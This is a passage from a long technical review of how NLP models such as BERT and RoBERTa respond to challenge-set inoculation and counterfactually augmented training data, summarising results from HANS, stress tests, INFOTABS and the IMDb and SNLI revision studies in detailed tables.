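| Numerical reasoning | uses pairs with quantities | the whole gap closes, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for the other model | falls substantially |

One hundred examples are less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, and Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the first two tests exploit gaps in the data that are easy to fill. But a model can pass each test by learning to ignore one fixed phrase. It could ignore "and false is not true" and still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction in every other sentence. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) points out that after such training, a model may still fail another challenge set for the same phenomenon, such as one with more complex syntax.

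The word overlap test also has a misleading name. McCoy and colleagues point out that the added phrase lowers the overlap between the sentences, because its words are usually missing from the premise. HANS tests the opposite case, full overlap. The quick success on the stress test therefore doesn't show how many examples a model would need for HANS.

The two cases of Outcome 2 are weaker evidence than they look. ESIM initially scored only 2.5 points lower on the length mismatch test than on MNLI, so there was little gap to close. The spelling result is more informative, because a version of ESIM that also processes individual characters adapted no better, but 1,000 examples may be too few to learn to recognize misspelled words.

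### A test of arithmetic that needs no arithmetic

The numerical test looks like the greatest success and is really a warning. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, and it is hard to believe that it learned to reason about quantities from so few. Liu and colleagues looked for an easier way to pass and found three rules, applied in order:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This covers 1,235 examples and is always right.
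- If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer neutral. This is right on 2,532 of 2,664 examples.
- Otherwise, answer entailment. This is right on 2,466 of the remaining 3,697.

The rules correctly label 6,233 of the 7,596 examples (82%) without comparing any numbers. In one test pair, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis is that he has less than 750 pounds. The second rule labels the pair neutral, although 350 is less than 750.

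Rules like these would also explain the drop in MNLI performance. Most MNLI pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that followed the first rule would call nearly all of them contradictions. Liu and colleagues didn't check whether ESIM had learned these particular rules, but one would expect similar rules to produce both a quick gain and a loss on the original test set. They left out the sixth stress test, on antonyms, because all its examples are contradictions and a model could pass by always answering "contradiction".

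Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in question answering. Adversarial SQuAD is a reading test in which each passage ends with a distracting sentence that resembles the question. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between one model's scores on the original and adversarial tests, but lowered its score on the original test by 7%. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence.

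Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) tested this suspicion in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* by shuffling the sentences in each passage. After standard inoculation with 700 examples, their model's F1 score rose by 10.3 points on Adversarial SQuAD but by only 4.9 on the shuffled version. About half the gain seems to depend on the distractor's position. Inoculating instead with 500 examples selected because the model's answers to them had varied most during training raised the two scores more, by 12.4 and 7.0 points, but didn't remove the difference. On TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, F1 fell by 1.8 points with random examples and 2.9 with the selected ones.

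### Retraining on the HANS templates

In a larger experiment, McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples generated from the 30 HANS templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI. None of the new examples occurs in HANS. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. The Decomposable Attention model reached only 26% on non-entailed overlap pairs, because it ignores word order and cannot tell "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor". Accuracy on MNLI rose by 0.3 points for BERT and ESIM but fell by 3.1 for SPINN and 6.4 for Decomposable Attention.

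A model could get these scores by memorizing 30 templates. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six templates and then testing the models on them. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on some of the omitted templates. For the first six rows, they left out both the entailed and the non-entailed version. For the last two, they left out one version and kept the other in the training data.

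| Omitted construction | Non-entailed: MNLI only | Non-entailed: with other templates | Entailed: MNLI only | Entailed: with other templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverb ("Probably..." / "Certainly...") | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| Clause after a verb ("said that..." / "remembered that...") | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 |
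| Clause after "unless" / "because" | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Main clause beside "unless" / "although" | 0 | 17 | 100 | 97 |
| Conjunction, one version omitted | 39 | 8 | 77 | 100 |
| Passive, one version omitted | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

BERT's clearest success is with adverbs. "Certainly the lawyers resigned" entails "The lawyers resigned", but "Probably the lawyers resigned" does not. In both cases the words of the hypothesis appear consecutively in the premise, so BERT could tell the cases apart only by using the adverb. It did so without seeing either template in training.

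The result for "unless" and "because" is very different. BERT labeled almost every pair of this form as non-entailed. It therefore scored 100% on the non-entailed pairs but got nearly all the entailed ones wrong, so the 100% doesn't show perfect transfer.

The results on passives are the strongest evidence for the pattern-only view. When the passives in the added data were all non-entailed, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, although it had got them all right before. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. When the passives in the added data were all entailed, BERT got every non-entailed passive wrong.

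A rule about word order, like the one that could explain much of the gain from inversion, would produce the same two zeros. It would also explain why accuracy on entailed "untangled" relative clauses, whose words change order, fell from 98% to 20%. But it can't explain the result for conjunctions. When the added data contained only entailed conjunctions, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed ones fell from 39% to 8%, even though their words change order too. For conjunctions, BERT does seem to have learned a label for the template.

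Average accuracy on the 15 non-entailed templates rose from 12% with training on MNLI alone to 56% when examples from other templates, but not the tested one, were added. On the 15 entailed templates, it fell from 98% to 73%. A model that had learned only the patterns in its training data would not have improved on the non-entailed templates left out of training, so the strict version of the view is wrong. However, accuracy across all 30 templates rose only modestly, from 55% to 64%.

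McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another team's dataset of comparative sentences, a type HANS lacks. In the non-entailed pairs, the hypothesis swaps the two things that the premise compares. Adding the HANS-like examples to BERT's training data raised accuracy on these pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the gain did not simply reflect a general shift toward predicting "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues suspect that length matters because most HANS sentences are short. If so, part of what BERT learned depended on sentence length, an incidental property of the templates. Swapping the things compared also closely resembles swapping subject and object, which the added data did contain.

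### Inoculation on tables

In table-based inference, the premise is a table instead of a sentence. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, studied a RoBERTa-large model trained on INFOTABS, a dataset of 23,738 pairs whose premises are Wikipedia infoboxes. They made some challenge examples by editing the hypothesis, for example changing an album's length from 46 minutes to 56. They made others by editing the table, so that the correct answer no longer matched facts the model might have memorized from Wikipedia. They then continued training the model on 100, 200 or 300 edited examples.

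With 100 edited hypotheses, accuracy on edits that change the label rose from 51% to 58%. Accuracy fell from 75% to 67% on the standard test set, and also fell on two harder test sets, one with small adversarial wording changes and one with tables on new topics. With 100 edited tables, accuracy rose from 44% to 50% on label-changing edits and fell from 75% to 70% on the standard test set. With 300 edited tables, it was 52% on label-changing edits and 67% on the standard test set. Gupta and colleagues class both experiments as Outcome 3.

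Some of the lost accuracy may come from the mix of labels. Neither kind of edit included neutral pairs, so the model saw only entailments and contradictions during inoculation. After training on edited hypotheses, accuracy fell by less than a point on a sample of unedited test pairs that excluded neutral ones. This suggests that most of the 7-point loss came from the neutral pairs, because the model had mainly learned to stop answering "neutral". The label mix can't be the main explanation for the loss after training on edited tables, though, because accuracy on the corresponding sample fell from 72% to 66%.

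### Several challenge sets at once

If each set repairs one pattern, one response is to use many sets. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) tried this on INFOTABS in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*. They changed hypotheses in five ways (typos, negations, different numbers, different locations and paraphrases) and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 500 examples of each. The table shows percentage accuracy on each kind of change and on the standard test set.

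| Further training on | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases | Standard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57 | 47 | 67 | 70 | 67 | 73 |
| Typos | 59 | 44 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 75 |
| Negation | 53 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 62 | 67 |
| Numbers | 47 | 50 | 85 | 83 | 58 | 62 |
| Locations | 47 | 54 | 85 | 86 | 54 | 56 |
| Paraphrases | 58 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 67 | 74 |
| Negation, numbers and locations | 48 | 68 | 86 | 84 | 54 | 58 |
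| All five | 57 | 66 | 82 | 81 | 66 | 73 |

Negation examples raised accuracy on negation by 25 points and had little or no benefit elsewhere. Training on either number or location examples improved accuracy on the other. Both edits replace a detail in the hypothesis, so the model may have become better at checking details against the table. But its accuracy on the standard test fell by 11 to 17 points, which suggests that it had also picked up a bias, perhaps towards "contradiction".

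Mixing all five sets worked much better, raising accuracy on the challenge sets by 8.5 points on average. The standard test score was almost unchanged, though accuracy on tables about new topics fell by 3 points. When the researchers trained on the sets one after another, the results depended on the order. The best of four orders gave an average gain of 4.4 points, but two gave a loss because the model forgot the earlier sets.

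The model trained on the mix did well on the changes the mix contained. When the researchers left typos and paraphrases out of the mix, accuracy on those two fell by 10 and 13 points, respectively. They also tested the model trained on all five sets on a sixth change, swapping words within the hypothesis. They reported better robustness, but by their own figures accuracy fell from 79% before the extra training to between 72% and 75% afterwards. The test had only about 100 examples, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

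The same paper reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 received an explanation and worked examples in its prompt instead of further training. Its accuracy across the five kinds of change averaged 58% with no examples and 64% with ordinary worked examples, which contained no edits. Compared with no examples, a prompt about typos raised accuracy on all five kinds, to an average of 67%, but the prompts about each of the other four changes did slightly worse than the ordinary examples. Most of the typo prompt's gain therefore probably came from having worked examples of the task rather than from broad transfer from a single pattern.

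### The opposite bias at low overlap

HANS contains only sentence pairs with high word overlap. When overlap was low, BERT misclassified many SNLI entailments as non-entailments, which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse word-overlap bias. RoBERTa had a milder form of this bias. It correctly classified 69% of low-overlap entailments and 96% of low-overlap non-entailments.

They tested three methods meant to reduce reliance on heuristics. The first trains for 20 passes through the data, the second trains further on about 66,000 pairs that were hard for a simpler model to learn, and the third uses a weak model to give less weight to examples that shallow cues can solve. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 29% to 33% with the first method, 56% with the second and 62% with the third. None of the methods fixed the reverse bias, and the models performed about the same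 as before on pairs with low overlap.

This is only indirect evidence about small counterexample sets, since none of the three methods uses one. But it shows that a better score on HANS may be a poor guide to performance on the rest of the scale. A set of subject-object swaps has no low-overlap pairs, so it doesn't train a model to accept entailments that share few words with the premise, which would require intended-only examples.

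One result from Rajaee and colleagues counts against the pattern-only view. They removed all 782 non-entailments with full overlap from the 66,000 hard pairs and trained BERT on the rest. It then scored 50% on non-entailed HANS pairs, compared with 56% after training on the complete set and 29% without the extra training. The model improved on a pattern missing from the extra data, although that data set was large.

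### Would more varied examples solve the problem?

Min and colleagues knew of the earlier results and built their inverted pairs from MNLI sentences instead of templates to avoid overfitting. The pairs varied in vocabulary and structure and looked quite different from HANS. They argue that the gains on other constructions go beyond inoculation.

This is a good answer to the objection that BERT memorized HANS, because BERT had no HANS templates to memorize and still scored 100% on the HANS swaps. It also addresses the concern about sentence length, at least in principle, since MNLI sentences vary far more than template sentences do.

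It doesn't cover the failures on passives, the small gains on the subsequence and constituent heuristics, or the loss of accuracy where the overlap heuristic is right. Using sentences from a corpus prevents a model from relying on a fixed vocabulary or a few sentence frames, but the change made to those sentences can still be uniform. Every inverted pair has the same label, and its two sentences have nearly the same words in a different order. Naik and colleagues' word overlap and negation tests also start from real MNLI pairs, and only the phrase added at the end is regular. The edited INFOTABS examples also come from varied human-written hypotheses, but the model still got worse on the original test sets.

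Part of that damage may be due to the training procedure. In inoculation, the model sees only challenge examples in the final stage, so it can lose accuracy on the original task. Min and colleagues mixed their examples into MNLI without lowering accuracy on it, and mixing in 30,000 HANS-like examples did not lower BERT's MNLI accuracy either. Outcome 3 therefore does not reliably predict the effect of the same examples in a full training set. But mixing does not always prevent narrow learning. BERT failed completely on the omitted passives after training on a mixed set, and the failure did not show in its MNLI accuracy.

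## The view that minimally edited pairs teach what decides the label

Human editors can vary their changes more than a script can. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to edit existing examples, making only the changes each text needed for a different label to become correct. The edited text, called a counterfactually revised example, joins the training set along with the original, called the seed example. On this view, the model learns what decides the label from the difference between the two texts, and nobody has to know in advance which heuristic it might learn.

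### A causal definition of spuriousness

"Horror" and "dull" may predict a negative review equally well in the training data, so accuracy on that data can't explain why "horror" is a worse reason for the label. Kaushik and colleagues use causal reasoning to distinguish the two. An association between a feature and a label is spurious if it results from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a causal path between them. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a search engine that returns positive reviews for famous films. In data collected this way, "Titanic" would predict a positive label, but replacing it with another title would not change the reviewer's verdict.

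The definition suggests that editors should change only the words needed to flip the label. Every word they leave alone then ends up equally common under both labels. In an invented example, an editor turns the negative review "A dull horror film with a weak script" into "A gripping horror film with a strong script", and the positive review "A gripping romantic film with a strong cast" into "A dull romantic film with a weak cast".

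| Word | Originals: negative / positive | Originals and revisions: negative / positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| horror, script | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| romantic, cast | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| dull, weak | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| gripping, strong | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |

When trained only on the original reviews, a model that counts words can rely on "horror" as much as on "dull". Adding the revisions makes "horror" useless for predicting the label, however skewed the originals are. If 90 of 100 horror reviews are negative, 90 of their 100 revisions are positive, which makes 100 of each. The originals have to stay in the training set because the revisions on their own have the opposite skew.

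The edits go in both directions, so a model also can't benefit from preferring one label, though it could with Min and colleagues' inverted pairs.

### Collecting the edits

Kaushik and colleagues hired editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They excluded the longest fifth of the film reviews in the IMDb dataset and took 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers edited each review and were told to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, which left 60 reviews without a usable one. They picked one revision at random for each of the other reviews, which gave 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

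The editors reversed reviews' verdicts in many ways, such as replacing adjectives, adding qualifiers, putting sarcastic quotation marks around praise and changing a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two editors of the same review seldom changed the same places. Of the positions that either editor changed, both changed only about a quarter on average (42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest). A review therefore has many possible minimal edits, and each pair in the dataset shows one of them.

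For NLI, the workers revised each SNLI pair four times, changing the hypothesis twice and the premise twice, once for each of the other two labels. In one pair, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entailed the hypothesis "Students are indoors", and a worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field" to make it a contradiction. In another, a worker changed the "elderly woman" of the premise to an "elderly person", so that a hypothesis about an elderly woman no longer followed. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers settled disagreements. They kept a seed pair only if all four revisions were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set has 6,664 revised pairs.

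In pilot studies, editing a review took about five minutes and editing an NLI sentence took about four. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check, for a total of $10,778. Scripted examples cost almost nothing, so these edits have to be considerably more useful to be worth collecting.

### Results on film reviews

The table gives accuracy in percent, first on original test reviews and then on revised ones. Chance is 50%. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM) use only word frequencies. The Bi-LSTM processes words in sequence but is not pretrained.

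| Training reviews | Naive Bayes | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,707 originals | 74.9 / 47.3 | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 50.9 / 88.7 | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 86.1 / 91.2 | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 82.4 / 48.2 | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 84.3 / 42.8 | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
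| 19,000 originals, 1,707 revisions | 85.2 / 48.4 | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The Bi-LSTM trained on originals did little better than chance on the revisions. When trained on both, it scored 92.0% on revised reviews and 81.5% on originals (the paper's introduction gives 81.7%). BERT trained on originals scored only five points lower on the revisions than on the originals. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text was varied enough to weaken the spurious patterns, which would leave less for training on the revisions to correct.

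Compared with the same number of ordinary reviews, the revisions raised BERT's accuracy by 9.0 points on revised reviews and lowered it by 1.7 on originals. The gain is weak evidence of better language understanding, since Naive Bayes, which does not use word order, scored 91.2% on the same revised reviews. Editors often removed "bad" and "worst" and added "great" and "best", so a model that relies on such words can classify most revisions correctly.

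Naive Bayes stayed below chance on revised reviews when the 1,707 revisions were added to 19,000 originals, because there were too few revisions to offset the skew in the originals. BERT gained 5.6 points on revised reviews from the same addition and lost nothing on originals, so it can benefit without a revision for every original.

Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the training reviews to test how well the remaining text predicted the label. That text fit either label, but Naive Bayes, the SVM and the Bi-LSTM trained on it still scored between 58% and 60% on intact test reviews. BERT scored at chance.

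### Reviews that no editor touched

The same editors revised the reviews used for training and testing, so tests on other kinds of text are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five models on Amazon product reviews, Twitter messages and Yelp reviews. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, models trained on a combination of original and revised reviews did better than those trained on an equal number of original reviews. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1% with the combined data and 80.0% with only original reviews.

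These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, repeated the comparison with equal numbers.

| Model and test set | First test: originals | First test: combined | Equal labels: originals | Equal labels: combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
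| BERT, Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 |
| BERT, Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| Naive Bayes, Amazon | 66.9 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Naive Bayes, Twitter | 64.6 | 73.9 | 63.7 | 72.4 |
| Naive Bayes, Yelp | 77.5 | 89.6 | 82.3 | 86.3 |

Every gain remained, but most of the gains on product and business reviews shrank. The gain for Naive Bayes on Amazon fell from 15.7 points to 4.3, so a change in how often the model answered "positive" probably accounted for much of the original gain. The human edits also did better on all three test sets than revisions by the text-rewriting programs of the time.

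### Results on inference

The NLI results are more mixed. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| 3,332 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| 3,332 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 | 57.2 |
| Originals and all revisions (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
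| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

With training set size held equal, training on the revisions raised accuracy on revised pairs by 11.7 points and lowered it on SNLI by 4.3 points. Almost all of the gain came from revised premises. Training on the full SNLI set, which is sixty times as large and contains no revisions, gave nearly as high accuracy on revised pairs overall and higher accuracy on revised hypotheses.

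The test with revised premises is unusually hard for models that use only the hypothesis. It pairs each original hypothesis with new premises, one for each of the two labels it did not have before. A model that has learned to predict the original label from the hypothesis therefore gets both new pairs wrong. A hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on ordinary pairs and 15.4% on these, far below the 34.6% from always predicting the most common label. BERT could therefore improve substantially on this test just by no longer relying on hypothesis cues, without getting better at comparing the two sentences.

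The revisions weakened those cues. In the combined training set, three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis but have different labels. The hypothesis-only model trained on this set got 44.0% of SNLI right. Kaushik and colleagues compare this with the 69.0% from a model trained on 500,000 pairs. With 8,300 ordinary pairs the figure is 60.2%, so the revisions account for only about 16 points of the 25-point fall. The 44.0% is still nine points above the score for always giving the most common label. Those nine points seem to come from the original pairs, because a model trained on the revisions alone got 32.4%.

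### Can a model recognize the editors' style?

If edited texts read differently from originals, a model could keep its heuristic and reverse it for texts that look edited. It would treat "horror" as evidence of a negative review in an original and of a positive review in a revision, which would fit the combined training set well. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original texts from revised ones, and BERT was right on 77.3% of reviews, where chance is 50%. On NLI pairs, it scored 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses, while always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. The problem therefore seems confined to the reviews.

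In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, Schmaltz (2019) trained a BERT-based classifier on the 1,707 revised reviews. As a control, he replaced the reviews they were edited from with other originals, so that the training set never included both a review and its revision.

| Training reviews (about 3,400 each) | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals only | 92.8 | 88.7 |
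| Revisions with their own seeds | 90.6 | 96.5 |
| Revisions with other originals | 89.5 | 95.7 |

Seven of the 7.8 points gained on revised reviews remained without the pairing, so the model gets little from seeing both versions of the same text. Schmaltz concludes that much of the reported benefit comes from the different language of the revisions. That may be so, but the control can't separate this explanation from the causal one. The words that editors left alone have the opposite skew in the revisions from the one they have in the originals, so mixing revisions with any similar set of originals roughly cancels the skew, whether or not the reviews match.

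The results on outside text are better evidence against a reversed heuristic. Nobody had edited the Amazon, Twitter or Yelp texts, so a model that reversed its heuristic only for text that looks edited should not have improved on them. But Schmaltz found no consistent benefit on Twitter from adding the revisions, so the gain on Twitter may depend on the model.

### A linear model of the effect

The second paper by Kaushik and colleagues uses a very simple model to explain why a classifier relies on a shortcut feature at all. A hidden common cause z influences both the intended feature x₁ and the shortcut feature x₂, but only x₁ influences the label score y:

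x₁ = b·z + u₁,  x₂ = c·z + u₂,  y = a·x₁ + u

The u terms are independent random variation. Linear regression on a large sample gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight zero. Although x₂ is correlated with y, it adds nothing once x₁ is known.

The result changes if the model sees x₁ only through noise. The weight on x₁ falls to a/(1 + λ), where λ is proportional to the variance of the noise, and x₂ now gets some weight because it carries information about z and therefore about the true x₁. Setting a, b, c and the variances of z and the u terms to 1 gives these weights:

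| Variance of noise on x₁ | Variance of noise on x₂ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents some features imperfectly, which has an effect similar to blurring the words of a review. A genre word is easy to detect, while a reviewer's verdict may depend on irony or a qualification, so the model relies on the genre.

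The editor intervenes on x₁, setting it to a new value regardless of z. This removes the connection between the label and x₂, so the weight on x₂ drops to zero even if x₁ remains noisy.

Kaushik and colleagues also consider the opposite direction of causation, in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words. In that case, the model gives the shortcut some weight even without noise, because the words are an imperfect sign of the opinion. The editor is asked to write the review that would have existed had the opinion been different and everything else the same, which also breaks the association between the shortcut and the label. Both versions assume that editors change everything relevant. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show in a similar linear model that editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than editing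 none.

### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

If the edited words in real text correspond to x₁, the linear model predicts that replacing them with random words should push a classifier towards shortcuts and hurt it most on other kinds of text. Replacing unedited words should lower accuracy on IMDb but help, or at least do less harm, elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues tested this on the 1,707 original reviews, using the revisions only to identify the words the editors had changed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

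| Model | Words replaced in training | IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVM | none | 87.8 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| SVM | all edited words | 76.7 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM | all unedited words | 78.0 | 76.9 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| BERT | none | 87.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| BERT | all edited words | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BERT | 20% of unedited words | 87.0 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 85.3 |
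| BERT | all unedited words | 71.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Both kinds of noise lowered its accuracy by about ten points on IMDb, but on the three other test sets, noise in the edited words lowered it to chance or below, while noise in the unedited words raised it. This contrast disappeared when Kaushik and colleagues chose the words by a neural network's attention weights instead of human edits. On Yelp, for example, the SVM scored 75.9% with noise in the selected words and 74.4% with noise in the rest.

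BERT fits the prediction only partly. Adding a little noise to the unedited words improved its performance on Amazon and Yelp, but replacing all of them hurt it badly on every dataset. Most words in a review are unedited, so replacing them all leaves a few meaningful words among random ones. BERT interprets words in context, which probably makes it more vulnerable to this than a model that ignores word order.

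The NLI version used words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label instead of words they had edited. Replacing all the highlighted words with noise lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, and replacing all the others lowered it to 70.8%. But Kaushik and colleagues had selected pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these pairs had few other words to replace. When they repeated the test on pairs with similar numbers of both, accuracy on revised premises fell by 15 points with noise in the highlighted words and by 4 with noise in the rest. Highlighted words clearly matter more, but replacing the others did not bring the improvement seen with the SVM.

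Researchers still use such interventions to diagnose classifiers. In *UNMASK*, a text generator rewrites an example until a suspected feature is gone, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models, which score language models' answers, on edited pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant attribute.

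### Features that matter but don't decide

The causal definition works best for features that have no bearing on the label, such as a film's title. Joshi and colleagues point out that negation and word overlap do bear on it. They describe each feature by its probability of necessity, which is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label, and its probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. A film's title has low values for both, while "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient.

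The same is true of word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" in the hypothesis with "guard" reduces the overlap but also makes the pair neutral. A synonym would reduce the overlap without changing the label, so overlap passes the causal test only when the editor chooses the replacement carefully.

Joshi and colleagues tested whether removing the correlation is enough for such a feature. They trained RoBERTa-large on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with equal numbers for each label, so overlap didn't predict the label. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. When they did the same with a meaningless feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly depended on whether the marks were present. They suggest that low-overlap entailments require knowledge that balanced high-overlap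 pairs can't teach, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reject the causal boundary and treat any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious in a test of language understanding. Even "amazing" should not predict the label by itself, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. By this standard, minimal edits remove some artifacts and strengthen others. In the two-review example, "horror" loses its association with the label, but "dull" becomes a more reliable cue.

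Gardner and colleagues' mathematical analysis leads to different advice for editors. Under strong assumptions, including that edits to different words are independent, an edited set has no single-word cues if the label changes in half of the edits affecting each word. They compared two sets of expert edits. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the median rate of label changes per word was 43%, and almost no word in the edited questions still detectably predicted the answer. In the IMDb edits, the label always changed, and they saw no apparent improvement over the original reviews. But they examined only the edited reviews, whereas Kaushik and colleagues combine originals and revisions to cancel the skew of unedited words. Adding edits that leave the label unchanged would also address the sentiment words, which the flipped pairs only make more predictive.

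## The view that variety matters more than counterexamples

The money and time spent revising an old example could go toward a new one instead, so a fair test of counterfactually revised examples compares them with ordinary examples of equal number or equal cost. On this view, the revisions lose their advantage in such a comparison, because a minimal edit keeps most of the seed example and adds few new words, sentence structures or topics. Those additions help a model handle unfamiliar text more than pairs with opposite labels do.

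Kaushik and colleagues' NLI results don't settle whether variety matters more than counterexamples, because when the training sets were the same size, models did better on test data of the kind they were trained on. A third dataset is a more neutral test.

### A size-matched test on MNLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used MNLI for this purpose. They trained RoBERTa separately on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 seeds and revisions, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 seeds alone. They drew five samples of the ordinary pairs and ran each training 20 times with varied settings, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result.

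The median MNLI accuracy was no higher with the revisions than with the same number of new, ordinary pairs from SNLI. Both sets gave higher accuracy than the seeds alone.

Huang and colleagues then counted the distinct word sequences in each training set.

| Sequence length | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 seeds and revisions | 1,700 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
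| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The revised set has about 70% as many two- to four-word sequences as the ordinary set. The revisions added 21,000 four-word sequences to those in the seeds. Based on the ordinary column, the same number of new pairs would have added about 39,000, so a revision adds a little over half as much new wording as a new pair.

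These counts support the view that minimal edits add little variety, but they don't show that variety explains the accuracy. If variety were all that mattered, the revised set should have done worse than the ordinary one, but it did about as well. The revisions may have another benefit that makes up for the missing variety, or counting distinct word sequences may be too crude a measure of variety.

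On most of the challenge sets that Huang and colleagues tried, the revised and ordinary sets again gave similar results. The exception was Naik and colleagues' negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the revised set than after training on ordinary pairs. It also did worse than after training on the seeds alone, so adding thousands of correctly labelled revisions had made it less robust to the added negation. Accuracy on HANS, presumably on its non-entailed half, stayed below 3% throughout.

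### What an edit costs

Edited examples could still be the better choice if they cost less to produce. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) studied this in *More Bang for Your Buck* using BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages. Crowdworkers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and other workers checked the result. The resulting dataset has 17,323 questions in about 4,060 clusters, each containing a seed question and its edited versions.

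Khashabi and colleagues set the price of a new question at 1 and the price of an edit at r, the cost ratio. A budget b then pays for C clusters of c questions each, where

b = (1 + (c − 1) · r) · C

With a budget of 1,500, one can buy 1,500 unrelated questions or a number of four-question clusters that depends on r.

| Cost ratio r | Clusters of four | Questions in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 375 | 1,500 |
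| 0.6 | 536 | about 2,140 |
| 0.33 | 754 | about 3,020 |

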